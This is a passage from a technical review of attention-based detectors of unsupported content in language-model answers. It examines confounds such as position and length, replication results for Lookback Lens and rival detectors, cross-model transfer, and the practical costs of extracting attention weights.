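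In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1. On maths problems, the answer tokens attended strongly to the reasoning and much less to the question and instructions. The attention of some middle-layer heads moved through the reasoning in step with the answer. These heads hardly overlapped with the retrieval heads that the copying test finds. Changing the model's internal vectors at key reasoning tokens could change the final answer, so the answers depended on the reasoning.

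*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports the same forward movement on school maths problems, and finds that answer tokens repeatedly attend to a few key steps, such as the problem's constraints and the final conclusions. But maths questions are short and come with no passage, so we can't infer from low attention to a 50-token question how much a model would attend to a long article.

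Models that answer questions about images are a closer comparison, because the image plays the role of the passage. According to *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), reasoning models attend less to the image than the models they were built from do. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that attention to the image fell further as the reasoning grew longer, while attention to the instructions rose. A ratio that counts the image and instructions together as the prompt could miss this shift.

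Less attention to the image didn't by itself make the final answer wrong. *Seeing Through the Chain* found that when the reasoning contained no unsupported content, the answer almost never did either. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the rates of unsupported content in the reasoning and in the answer, and concluded that answers inherit errors from the reasoning through attention. If so, a detector that checked only the answer would miss the earlier point where the invented detail enters.

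Reasoning can also make detection harder in general. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that asking models to reason step by step reduced unsupported or false output but also weakened the signals that various detectors use.

Lookback detectors appear to be untested on answers that follow long reasoning about a passage. A useful test would label unsupported claims in both the reasoning and the answer, and compare the standard ratio with one that treats the reasoning as a separate segment, as Mi and colleagues treat the parts of a prompt.

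## Length, position and question wording as rival explanations

A lookback detector can score well without measuring whether the model used the passage. This happens when some other property of the text, called a *confound*, varies with both the ratios and the labels.

If unsupported claims usually come near the end of an answer, a classifier could learn to detect them by their position. For a head that gives the prompt a fixed share of its attention, the lookback ratio rises with the number of generated tokens, so the classifier could treat a high ratio at that head as a sign of an unsupported claim. It would rank many spans correctly but still miss an invented detail in the first sentence. Span length and question wording could mislead a classifier in the same way.

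### Position in the answer

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured where unsupported content appears in summaries. They asked four models to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, once in 100 to 200 words and once at about 30% of the article's length. The long summaries were shorter than requested. For articles of 7,000 tokens, the models wrote 751 to 925 words on average, although the prompt asked for 1,400 to 1,750.

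To score a summary, they split each sentence into single facts and used an entailment model to compare every fact with the article. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means better support. They then cut each summary into five equal parts and subtracted the score of the last part from the average of the first four. The table gives this drop in points out of 100, averaged over the eight article lengths.

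| Model | Drop in short summaries | Drop in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The figures in the Llama row come from the paper's appendix, because the main text prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name. Mistral is an exception only for long summaries, since its short ones also get worse at the end. Llama's long summaries also got worse at the end on arXiv and PubMed research papers and on government reports, at every article length.

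The position effect is consistent but small. In Llama's long Wikipedia summaries, the five parts average 0.73, 0.76, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.66, so nearly all of the decline comes in the last fifth. If we read these scores as shares of supported facts, a detector that flagged only the last fifth would have an AUROC of about 53 (multiplied by 100, as in the earlier tables). An effect this small can't explain the 82 to 91 that Lookback Lens reached on marked spans, although it may be larger in other models or tasks.

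Yang and colleagues also compared the attention weights behind the first, middle and last sentences of a summary. They report nearly four times as much attention for Llama's last sentence as for the other two, and similar amounts for all three in Mistral. As the output grew, attention became more concentrated on the generated text in most models, but not in Mistral. They conclude that this shift increases unsupported content.

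That is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is that the two occur together in most of four models. Another of their experiments is evidence against it. On articles of 7,000 tokens, they tried AdaCAD, a decoding method meant to keep the output closer to the supplied text. The first four parts of Llama's summaries improved from 0.74 to 0.80 on average, but the last part stayed at 0.64. If neglect of the article caused the late errors, we would expect the last part to improve the most.

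Late errors are not inevitable in summaries either. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 in the final segment. When Llama summarised an article in pieces of 2,048 tokens and then merged the results, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

A study of image captions suggests that position may stand in for something else. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, had three vision-language models describe 500 photographs. Objects that were not in the picture tended to appear late in the caption. The researchers then changed what the model had to work with:

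- They cropped 50 images to the central third and labelled them again by hand.
- They put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details.

Both changes moved the invented objects earlier. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues added more and more description while keeping the number of sentences in the prompt the same, and the invented objects moved earlier with each addition. They argue that a model starts inventing objects when it runs out of things it can recognise, which normally happens late.

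Running out of source material explains late errors in captions better than in summaries of long articles, where the model still has plenty to draw on. But a detector that had learned position would fail when the source contains little, because the model would run out of material early and make errors where the detector is least likely to flag them.

They also compared how well position alone detects invented objects with how well the image's share of attention does. That share is the closest thing in their study to a lookback measure.

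| Model | Position in caption | Attention share on the image | Similarity of attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.7 | 44.9 | 82.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.1 | 57.3 | 76.2 |

Position beat the attention share in all three models, so reports on attention-based detectors should include a position baseline. But the attention share is a single number, not a trained combination of ratios from many heads. The last column shows that attention can carry more information than position. To compute that score, the researchers made the model add another object after it had finished its caption. The model usually had to invent this object, and the researchers compared the attention patterns of earlier objects with its pattern. Unlike a lookback ratio, the score depends on where in the image the attention falls.

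Position also performs poorly at low false-positive rates, which AUROC doesn't show. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real objects, position caught only 4.3% of the invented objects in LLaVA's captions and 4.8% in Qwen's, no better than flagging objects at random.

### Length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well an answer's length predicts whether it is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from three collections, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table compares three length measures with three established detectors by AUROC, averaged over the collections. The second and third rows use ten sampled answers per question.

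| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 75.1 | 61.0 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 78.4 | 63.5 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Eigenscore (how much their internal vectors differ) | 74.7 | 69.4 |

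The best detector beat the best length measure by about three points on Llama and two on Mistral. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so much of what it measures may be length.

The models answered from memory, with no passage, and the study included no lookback detector, so its figures don't show how much of such a detector's score comes from length. But one cause of the pattern should carry over. An answer counts as unsupported if any part of it is, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims fails 19% of the time and an answer with eight fails 57% of the time. A detector that judges whole answers can benefit from this if its ratios vary with length.

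The labels can also depend on answer length. Many earlier studies marked an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always failed this test, whether or not they were correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, adding no information, the AUROC measured against these labels rose from 85.2 to as much as 96.4 on Natural Questions. Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-4o labelled their data by reading the document.

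### How the marked spans were cut

In the marked-span test of Lookback Lens, length has the opposite effect, because an unsupported span is usually a short phrase while a supported one can be an entire answer. For example, if the error covers tokens 41 to 48 of a 100-token answer, the unsupported span has eight tokens and the two supported spans have 40 and 52.

The cutting also ties labels to position. Each answer has exactly one opening span, which begins at its first token. About two-thirds of the Natural Questions answers were entirely correct, so their opening spans are supported. In the rest, the opening span is supported unless the error comes at the start. An opening span is therefore much more likely to be supported than a marked phrase from the middle of an answer.

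The classifier may be able to recognise these opening spans. Suppose the software gives every head a ratio of 1 at the first token, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues do, and one head's ratio is 0.05 at all other tokens. That head's average is 0.074 over a 40-token opening span and 0.145 over a ten-token correct answer, compared with 0.05 over a span from later in the answer. Since the shift appears in all 1,024 heads, a logistic regression could easily detect it.

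The good transfer between tasks doesn't rule this out, because Chuang and colleagues cut the summaries and the answers by the same rule, so any clue the cutting creates in one dataset also exists in the other. Sliding windows remove most of these clues, since every window has eight tokens and only one window per answer includes the first token. Transfer scores are much lower on windows, as we would expect if the clues had helped, but mixing supported and unsupported tokens in one window would also lower the scores.

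One result counts against length as the whole explanation. Chuang and colleagues trained an entailment model on the same labels, with inputs that reflected each span's length, but it did much worse than Lookback Lens on transfer between tasks. If length alone separated the two classes well, the entailment model would probably have learned to use it. Its inputs didn't include each span's position in the answer, so its poor score is little evidence for or against position as an explanation.

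Position inside the unsupported span may matter too. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) used RAGTruth's human labels and found that, across several models, the first unsupported token is far easier to detect than the ones after it. A detector that averages over a marked phrase would then keep much of this signal if the phrase is short but dilute it if the phrase is long. A window that covers only the end of a phrase would miss the first token.

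### The question and the system text

Geissler and colleagues tested how much a lookback detector's score depends on attention to the question and the system text. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions from Natural Questions and from the twelve datasets in RAGBench, which covers finance, medicine, law and other fields. A search system retrieved up to ten chunks of text per question, and a filter removed those it classified as untrustworthy. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was consistent.

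They combined the datasets into four groups of about 6,500 answers each. The percentages show how many answers GPT-3.5 accepted.

| Group | Datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | TAT-QA 49.7%, ExpertQA 59.5%, CUAD 57.1% |
| 1 | FinQA 49.5%, MS MARCO 74.1%, TechQA 50.9%, DelucionQA 77.7% |
| 2 | PubMedQA 78.6%, HotPotQA 78.8%, CovidQA 73.9% |
| 3 | Natural Questions 65.1%, HAGRID 74.1%, eManual 69.2% |

For each group, the researchers trained one classifier on ratios for the whole prompt and another on separate ratios for the retrieved chunks, then tested both on all four groups. Within a group, the whole-prompt classifier reached an AUROC of up to 82 and the chunk classifier up to 77. Scores dropped by up to 16 points when the test group differed from the training group. The whole-prompt classifier scored up to 12 points higher than the chunk classifier, and its advantage was clearest when the groups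 differed. The abstract says the method detects inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%", but 77 is an AUROC, not the share of inconsistent answers the method detects.

The chunk classifier has ten times as many inputs, so it might have overfitted. It scored slightly higher than the whole-prompt classifier in training (about 86 to 88, versus 84 to 86) but lower in testing. To check for overfitting, Geissler and colleagues averaged the ratios over the chunks, which left one input per head. This helped on some transfers, but no test score rose above 77. They conclude that the rest of the whole-prompt classifier's advantage comes from attention to the system text and the question, and that the classifier partly learns which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. For example, finance questions may be more error-prone.

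The table shows that this is possible. If group 1 had equal numbers of answers from its four datasets, a classifier that recognised only the dataset and ranked answers by that dataset's acceptance rate would have an AUROC of 64 without looking at any passage. In group 2, where the rates are similar, its AUROC would be only 53. If the conclusion is right, the whole-prompt classifier's advantage within groups should be larger in group 1 than in group 2.

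The transfer results fit this explanation less well. Knowing that finance questions are difficult should help a classifier most within its training group and very little on medical questions. Yet the whole-prompt classifier's advantage was larger across groups than within them. Groups 0 and 1 both contain finance questions, but this overlap can't account for every pair of groups.

Another explanation is that facts from the passage reach the answer through the question's tokens. This was possible here because the question came after the chunks. Ignoring the question would then discard a real sign of support. That sign would help on any kind of question, so this explanation fits the transfer results better.

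The filter is a third possible explanation. Only 61.4% of TAT-QA questions and 75.8% of FinQA questions had at least one chunk that passed it. When no chunk passes, all the chunk ratios are zero and the chunk classifier cannot distinguish one answer from another, but the whole-prompt classifier still has ratios for the system text and the question. If these answers stayed in the data, they would put the chunk classifier at a disadvantage. The number of zeros also depends on how many chunks passed the filter, which varies by dataset, so the chunk ratios may reveal the type of question too.

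Geissler and colleagues recommend the chunk ratios despite their lower scores, because they exclude attention unrelated to retrieval. This is reasonable if the question only reveals the topic, but it discards useful evidence if the question also relays facts from the passage. The experiment doesn't show which is the case.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control would be a logistic regression that uses only the span's length, its starting position and the length of the prompt, trained and tested on the same data as the lookback detector. If it scored close to 80 on marked spans, the transfer scores of 82 to 85 for Lookback Lens would mean much less. On eight-token windows, where span length is constant, it would measure the effect of position.

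A stricter control matches supported and unsupported spans by position and prompt length. For example, an unsupported span at tokens 41 to 48 would be paired with a supported span at tokens 41 to 48 of another answer whose prompt has a similar length. An even stricter control would sample many answers to the same prompt and compare supported and unsupported spans at the same position. The question, system text and passage would then be identical in each comparison, so a detector that had only learned which questions are hard would do no better than chance.

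The most informative way to test the Geissler result would be to put the question before the passage. These models attend only to earlier tokens, so the question's tokens could no longer take in information from the passage. If the advantage remained, that would point to question type as the explanation. If it disappeared, that would point to the question's tokens relaying facts from the passage. The new order could also change how well the model answers, so the answers would need new labels. A separate classifier given only the question's text would show how well the topic alone predicts errors.

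Chuang and colleagues came close to a matched test when they used Lookback Lens to guide generation. At each step, it chose among eight continuations of the same prompt and earlier text, so position and question wording could not affect the choice. Guidance still raised the share of acceptable XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. When classifiers trained on hidden states made the choice instead, the share did not improve, ranging from 47.5% to 48.9%.

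This is the best evidence that Lookback Lens measures something beyond the confounds. The gain also appeared with continuations of 16 tokens (57.7%) and, more weakly, with four (53.2%). On Natural Questions, the lookback and hidden-state classifiers performed about equally. The test also does not rule out one effect of length, because a detector that favoured continuations that end the summary early would produce shorter summaries with fewer claims to get wrong.

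## Repeat tests on other models and datasets

Three research groups have run Lookback Lens on their own data, always as a baseline for a new detector. In most of these tests it scored lower than Chuang and colleagues reported, and in some it did no better than guessing. Researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune the old one, so the details of each setup matter.

### A rerun on Llama-2

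Matys and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They kept Llama-2-7B-chat, greedy decoding, eight-token windows and GPT-4o as the judge. They tested the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released, then trained new ones with the released script on their own data.

The table shows transfer between tasks, as AUROC multiplied by 100. "Answers" means a classifier trained on Natural Questions, and "summaries" means one trained on CNN/DM.

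| Detector | Answers → XSum | Answers → CNN/DM | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original report | – | 66.1 | – | 66.0 |
| Lookback Lens, released classifiers | 66.6 | 63.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 64.3 | 68.1 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| AggTruth passage sum, all heads | 58.2 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 66.0 |
| AggTruth passage sum, selected heads | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 66.0 |

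The rerun roughly confirms the original result for transfer from answers to summaries. For transfer from summaries to answers, Lookback Lens scores between 50.6 and 52.3, down from the 66.0 that Chuang and colleagues reported. AggTruth's passage sum, which adds up each head's attention to the passage, scores 66.0 to 72.4 in the same direction, so this transfer is possible with attention weights alone.

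The row for selected heads overstates AggTruth's performance. Matys and colleagues tried several ways of choosing heads and reported the one that came closest, on average, to the best scores on the test sets, so the test results influenced the choice. On XSum, selecting heads adds almost nine points, and without it the passage sum does worse than Lookback Lens. But in the transfer from summaries to answers, the best selector kept 96% of the heads and changed the scores by at most 0.2 points, so AggTruth's advantage there doesn't depend on the selection.

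The rerun also included tests on a second dataset for the same task. The retrained Lookback Lens scored 83.3 in cross-validation on Natural Questions and 75.2 on HotPotQA. For summaries, its score fell from 88.2 on CNN/DM to 70.0 on XSum. Scores for classifiers trained on hidden states fell further, from 94–98 in cross-validation to 68–74. This fits the suspicion that the high same-task scores for windows in the original paper came partly from testing on text very similar to the training text.

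### Possible causes of the gap

The released classifiers were trained on answers to one set of prompts, and Matys and colleagues tested them on answers to another. This mismatch can lower scores substantially. A released classifier trained on Natural Questions scored only 55.4 on HotPotQA, about 20 points below the retrained one, although both datasets pair questions with supporting documents. Retraining removes the mismatch, but the retrained classifier still failed when it was trained on summaries and tested on answers.

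The labels also differed. GPT-4o judged 74.4% of the CNN/DM summaries truthful in the rerun, compared with 49.6% in the original. For the Natural Questions answers, the figures were 54.9% and 67.8%. The model, decoding and judge were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the choice of examples or the judging instructions. The retrained classifier therefore had about half as many faulty summaries to train on. That could weaken it, but the passage sum was trained on the same summaries and labels and still transferred.

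The remaining candidates are differences between the two methods. AggTruth counts only attention to the passage, takes each token's weights one step later, and adds the passage's percentage of all tokens as an input. Its classifier also rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and gives the rarer class more weight in training. Chuang and colleagues used the default settings, which do neither. Rescaling could matter because a head whose ratio varies only between 0.02 and 0.05 needs a very large coefficient to affect the verdict, and logistic regression penalises large coefficients.

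Matys and colleagues changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. Counting the whole prompt is the one that might explain why only one direction failed. Summarisation prompts contain no question, so a classifier trained on summaries can't learn how attention to a question relates to support. But every prompt in the question-answering test contains a question. Computing the lookback ratio on the passage alone, with everything else unchanged, would test this guess.

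### Llama-3.1, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2

Matys and colleagues left Lookback Lens out of their tests on newer models because its code was hard to adapt beyond Llama-2. Those tests therefore evaluate attention to the passage as a signal, but not the lookback ratio. The table gives results for AggTruth with all heads and for a classifier that uses hidden states from eight layers below the top. The JS-Div variant measures how far each head departs from its layer's average.

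| Model and detector | Answers → XSum | Answers → CNN/DM | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, JS-Div | 68.7 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states | 60.6 | 62.3 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, JS-Div | 65.1 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, hidden states | 61.1 | 63.4 | 52.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, passage sum | 63.7 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 57.2 |
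| Gemma-2-9B, hidden states | 57.9 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

AggTruth wins seven of the twelve comparisons. Its scores range from 57.2 to 85.4, and a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The choice of variant for each model also depends on the test scores.

When a model makes few errors, a classifier can have trouble learning to detect them. GPT-4o judged 92.6% of Gemma-2's CNN/DM summaries truthful, which leaves only about 74 faulty ones among 1,000 for training. The classifier trained on those summaries with hidden states from the top layer scored 31.6 on HotPotQA. A score below 50 means that it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

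Matys and colleagues also directly tested the basic hypothesis that a model attends more to the passage when it writes supported text. For every head, they used a t-test to compare the average passage sum in supported and unsupported examples. On most datasets and models, the averages were significantly higher for supported text, and on some datasets this held for almost every head.

The statistical test overstates the certainty of the result if it treats overlapping windows as independent examples. Position in the answer could also explain part of the difference, because total attention to the passage tends to fall as an answer gets longer and errors tend to come late.

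The fitted coefficients are much less orderly than the averages. One selector kept only the heads with positive coefficients, which in AggTruth's labelling are those where a higher passage sum counts towards "unsupported". These make up 46% of the heads in Llama-2. A classifier refitted on summaries using only these heads scored 69.2 on HotPotQA and 63.9 on Natural Questions, both within about three points of the scores for all heads. When heads are this strongly correlated, the sign of a coefficient is weak evidence of what the head does.

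### Near-zero scores on RAGTruth

Ogasa and Arase ran Lookback Lens on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported text, and measured how well it found individual unsupported tokens. They trained it with the original code, once on single tokens and once on eight-token windows. The table shows F1 as a percentage, with attention weights from two models.

| Detector | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries |
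|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, single tokens | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tokens | 9.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, windows | 11.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to mark unsupported text | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

Ogasa and Arase found that the classifier failed because it had fitted the majority class, so it nearly always answered "supported". In their test set, 5.0% of tokens are unsupported in question answering, 4.1% in business descriptions and 2.9% in summaries. By default, logistic regression flags a token only if it estimates that the token is more likely to be unsupported than supported. When one token in 20 is unsupported, the evidence from the ratios has to favour "unsupported" by a factor of 19 to outweigh the low starting odds. For summaries, the factor is about 34.

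A detector that flags almost no tokens gets a low F1 even if it ranks the tokens well, so an F1 near zero doesn't show that the ratios carry no information. Flagging every token, which takes no information at all, would have given an F1 of 9.6 on question answering, 7.9 on business descriptions and 5.6 on summaries, beating Lookback Lens on two of the three tasks.

The question-answering result suggests that the ranking had some value. With windows and Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged only about 1.2% of all tokens, but its precision was 54.3%, eleven times the base rate of unsupported tokens. Its recall was 12.6%. An AUROC would show whether the ranking also has value for the remaining tokens, but Ogasa and Arase report only precision, recall and F1.

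They suggest that long inputs add to the problem. The average input has 400 tokens in question answering, 788 in business descriptions and 723 in summaries. This is plausible, because a longer prompt lowers the lookback ratio of any head that keeps its share of attention constant. Many ratios then crowd near zero, leaving little variation for a classifier with the default penalty to use. But the three tasks also differ in the kind of text and the share of unsupported tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

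### Attention from a model that did not write the answer

Some of the models that wrote RAGTruth's answers are closed, so Ogasa and Arase took the attention weights from Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B instead, which they argue is more practical.

Text written by a different model is an unfavourable setting for Lookback Lens, since Chuang and colleagues considered attention weights less meaningful when a model processes text from another source. If Mistral-7B invents a date because its heads took no information from the passage, Llama-3-8B's heads may still attend to the passage when processing the same sentence, as they would for any other date. The ratios from Llama-3-8B may therefore not show the lapse in Mistral-7B's attention.

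The objection has limits, because attention from a second model can be informative. Ogasa and Arase's detector used the same two models and reached F1 scores of 40 to 56. Some of its lead over Lookback Lens may come from its classifier, which is more powerful than logistic regression and favours unbroken runs of flagged tokens. However, Ogasa and Arase found no improvement when they added the lookback ratios to their detector's inputs, which suggests that the ratios provided little extra information in this setting.

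A fairer test was possible with RAGTruth, because it includes answers by Llama-2-7B-chat, the model for which Chuang and colleagues built Lookback Lens. Testing only those answers, reading the attention from Llama-2-7B-chat itself and reporting AUROC would have removed both objections.

### Moving a classifier from one model to another

A classifier trained on one model's attention heads won't work on another model if the heads have different functions. Bar-Shalom and colleagues examined this with an example from RAGTruth's business descriptions. The record for a Santa Barbara restaurant lists different hours for different days and shows it as closed on Monday. Llama-2-7B wrote that it was open "Monday through Sunday", and Mistral-7B made the same mistake in other words. At the token "Sunday" in these two answers, the models' lookback ratios were uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

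Bar-Shalom and colleagues then repeated the comparison for all 104 unsupported words that both models wrote in response to the same input and that were single tokens in both. The average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19, so the example was typical.

The low correlation is less surprising given that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 13 in a layer and rearranging the matrix that combines their outputs to match would not change the function the model computes, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to order their heads the same way. The correlation shows that coefficients can't simply be copied from one model to another, but both models may still contain similar heads in different positions.

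Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose LEMON, a detector whose score doesn't depend on how the heads within a layer are numbered. It treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. One version mixes information from different heads and layers, while another processes each head separately and averages the results.

They compared it with Lookback Lens on RAGTruth. In one test, they trained the detectors on five models and tested them on the answers of a sixth. In the other, they trained the detectors on a single model and tested them on the other five. The six models were Llama-2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. Scores are AUROC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over models and tasks.

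| Detector | Trained on five models | Trained on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Lookback ratios with heads matched across models | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| LEMON, mixing heads and layers | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| LEMON, each head separately | 69.4 | 66.9 |

As expected from the mismatch between heads, the lookback classifier was close to guessing on a new model. The second row shows the effect of a simple repair that requires no labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues matched the new model's heads in each layer to those of a reference model so that their average ratios were as similar as possible. This raised the score by about six points after training on five models, but the gain was uneven. The score rose from 48.8 to 61.3 on Llama-2-7B but fell from 54.3 to 50.1 on Qwen2.5-3B.

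Noisy labels don't explain the low scores. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the answers of three of the models, and a manual check of 90 of these answers found that Qwen often flagged supported statements, mainly in question answering and business descriptions. But the answers of the other three models have human labels from RAGTruth, and Lookback Lens scored only 48.8, 53.9 and 49.5 on them.

Unlike Lookback Lens, LEMON also uses the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Without this input, its two versions scored 64.6 and 65.6, still 13 to 14 points ahead of the lookback classifier. A comparable network that used the probabilities but no attention scored 64.5. Either input alone therefore gives a score of about 65, and using both adds a few points.

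These results are for detectors trained on one model and applied to another. Chuang and colleagues did not claim that their classifier would transfer this way without a mapping. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the lookback classifier on labelled answers from the model it was to judge, most of LEMON's advantage disappeared. With ten labelled examples, LEMON adapted to the same examples was 2.2 points ahead, and with more examples the two were about level. The simpler lookback classifier therefore remains competitive when labels are available for the model being judged.

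### A comparison without Lookback Lens

Some recent papers omit Lookback Lens from their baselines. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector, RAGLens, with 20 others on RAGTruth and a second dataset, but not with Lookback Lens. RAGLens uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a few active features out of a large set. It takes the highest value of each feature over an answer, keeps the most informative features, and combines them in a simple additive model. With Llama-2-7B, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 84.1 on that model's own RAGTruth answers, while the best of the 20 baselines reached 74.6.

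These scores are for whole answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the window scores of Lookback Lens. The transfer results are still useful for judging the AggTruth rerun. When trained on RAGTruth summaries and tested on its question answering, RAGLens scored 82.5 with Llama-2-7B and 83.3 with Llama-2-13B. In the opposite direction, it scored 70.8 and 66.2.

Lookback Lens failed to transfer from summaries to answers, but RAGLens transferred more easily in that direction and AggTruth also transferred successfully. The failure therefore seems to lie with the lookback ratio or its classifier, not with an inherent difficulty in that kind of transfer. This is only supporting evidence, because the studies differ in their datasets and unit of judgement.

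### Lookback scores side by side

The table lists the main scores for classifiers that use lookback ratios over the whole prompt. It also includes the best result from Geissler and colleagues, who trained and tested on answers from the same group of datasets. A score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing only when the metric is AUROC.

| Test | Model supplying the attention | Task | Unit judged | Metric | Score |
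|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Answers → CNN/DM summaries | 8-token windows | AUROC | 66.1 |
| Matys and colleagues, released classifier | Llama-2-7B | Answers → CNN/DM summaries | 8-token windows | AUROC | 63.5 |
| Matys and colleagues, retrained | Llama-2-7B | Answers → CNN/DM summaries | 8-token windows | AUROC | 68.1 |
| Chuang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Summaries → Natural Questions | 8-token windows | AUROC | 66.0 |
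| Matys and colleagues, released classifier | Llama-2-7B | Summaries → Natural Questions | 8-token windows | AUROC | 50.6 |
| Matys and colleagues, retrained | Llama-2-7B | Summaries → Natural Questions | 8-token windows | AUROC | 52.1 |
| Geissler and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Questions in several fields | Whole answers | AUROC | up to 82 |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Six models, each new to the classifier | All three RAGTruth tasks | 8-token windows | AUROC | 51.5 |
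| Ogasa and Arase | Llama-3-8B, processing other models' answers | RAGTruth question answering | Single tokens | F1 | 20.5 |
| Ogasa and Arase | Llama-3-8B, processing other models' answers | RAGTruth business descriptions | Single tokens | F1 | 0.6 |
| Ogasa and Arase | Llama-3-8B, processing other models' answers | RAGTruth summaries | Single tokens | F1 | 0.0 |

Only the rows by Chuang and colleagues and by Matys and colleagues can be compared directly, and only on the same task. They share the model, window length, metric and source of test material, although the prompts, examples and labels differ.

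The score from Bar-Shalom and colleagues uses the same metric and window length, but it measures transfer to an unfamiliar model, and their windows don't overlap. It is comparable only with the scores of the other detectors in their experiment. The score of up to 82 from Geissler and colleagues is for whole answers within a single group of datasets, so it doesn't show that Lookback Lens works better on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. The F1 scores from Ogasa and Arase can be compared with those of other detectors on the same RAGTruth test tokens, but they can't be converted into AUROC.

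## Running a detector: access, memory, labels and thresholds

Attention weights exist only while a model processes text, so a lookback detector needs access to the software that runs the model. Companies that offer a model only through an API return the generated text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. Outsiders therefore can't compute lookback ratios for models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote a third of the answers in RAGTruth.

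### Fast attention code

Even with an open model, the usual software doesn't keep the attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for the Transformers library, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix of weights in memory, which slows the model down. Optimised versions rearrange the calculation to move less data, and they return each head's output without the weights.

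The programming library PyTorch has a fast attention function of this kind. Its developers removed the option to return weights when they made the function public, according to PyTorch's *[SDPA] Update SDPA API and make function Public (#92189)*. If a Transformers user requests the weights, the library prints a warning and switches to the slower basic version, according to Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa (#28802)*.

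The slowdown can be small. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed their detector, LEMON, on Llama-2-13B, monitoring added 6% to 8% to the time per token. The faster version added 2.6 milliseconds, of which the detector itself took 0.3 and the rest went into extracting the weights and updating LEMON's network of tokens. A lookback detector doesn't need that network. But they timed only one question-answering example, and the slowdown may be larger for long prompts, because the basic version then has more weights to store.

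A lookback detector could also avoid the slow version by running the fast function again with the same queries and keys, but with the values set to 1 for every prompt token and 0 for every generated token. The weighted average of these values is the prompt's share of attention, and the ratio follows from that share and the numbers of prompt and generated tokens. The extra run adds some computing time in every layer but doesn't require storing attention weights.

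### A second model as reader

A detector can run a closed model's answer through an open model and use the open model's attention weights, as in the RAGTruth tests by Ogasa and Arase, but those weights don't show how the closed model generated the answer.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, estimate the loss for another detector, ReDeEP, which combines a measure of attention to the passage with a measure of how much the model draws on stored knowledge. They ran ReDeEP on RAGTruth with two Llama-2 models as readers, first on the answers each model had written itself and then on the answers of all six models. Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100.

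| Reader | Its own 450 answers | All 2,700 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.7 | 73.7 |
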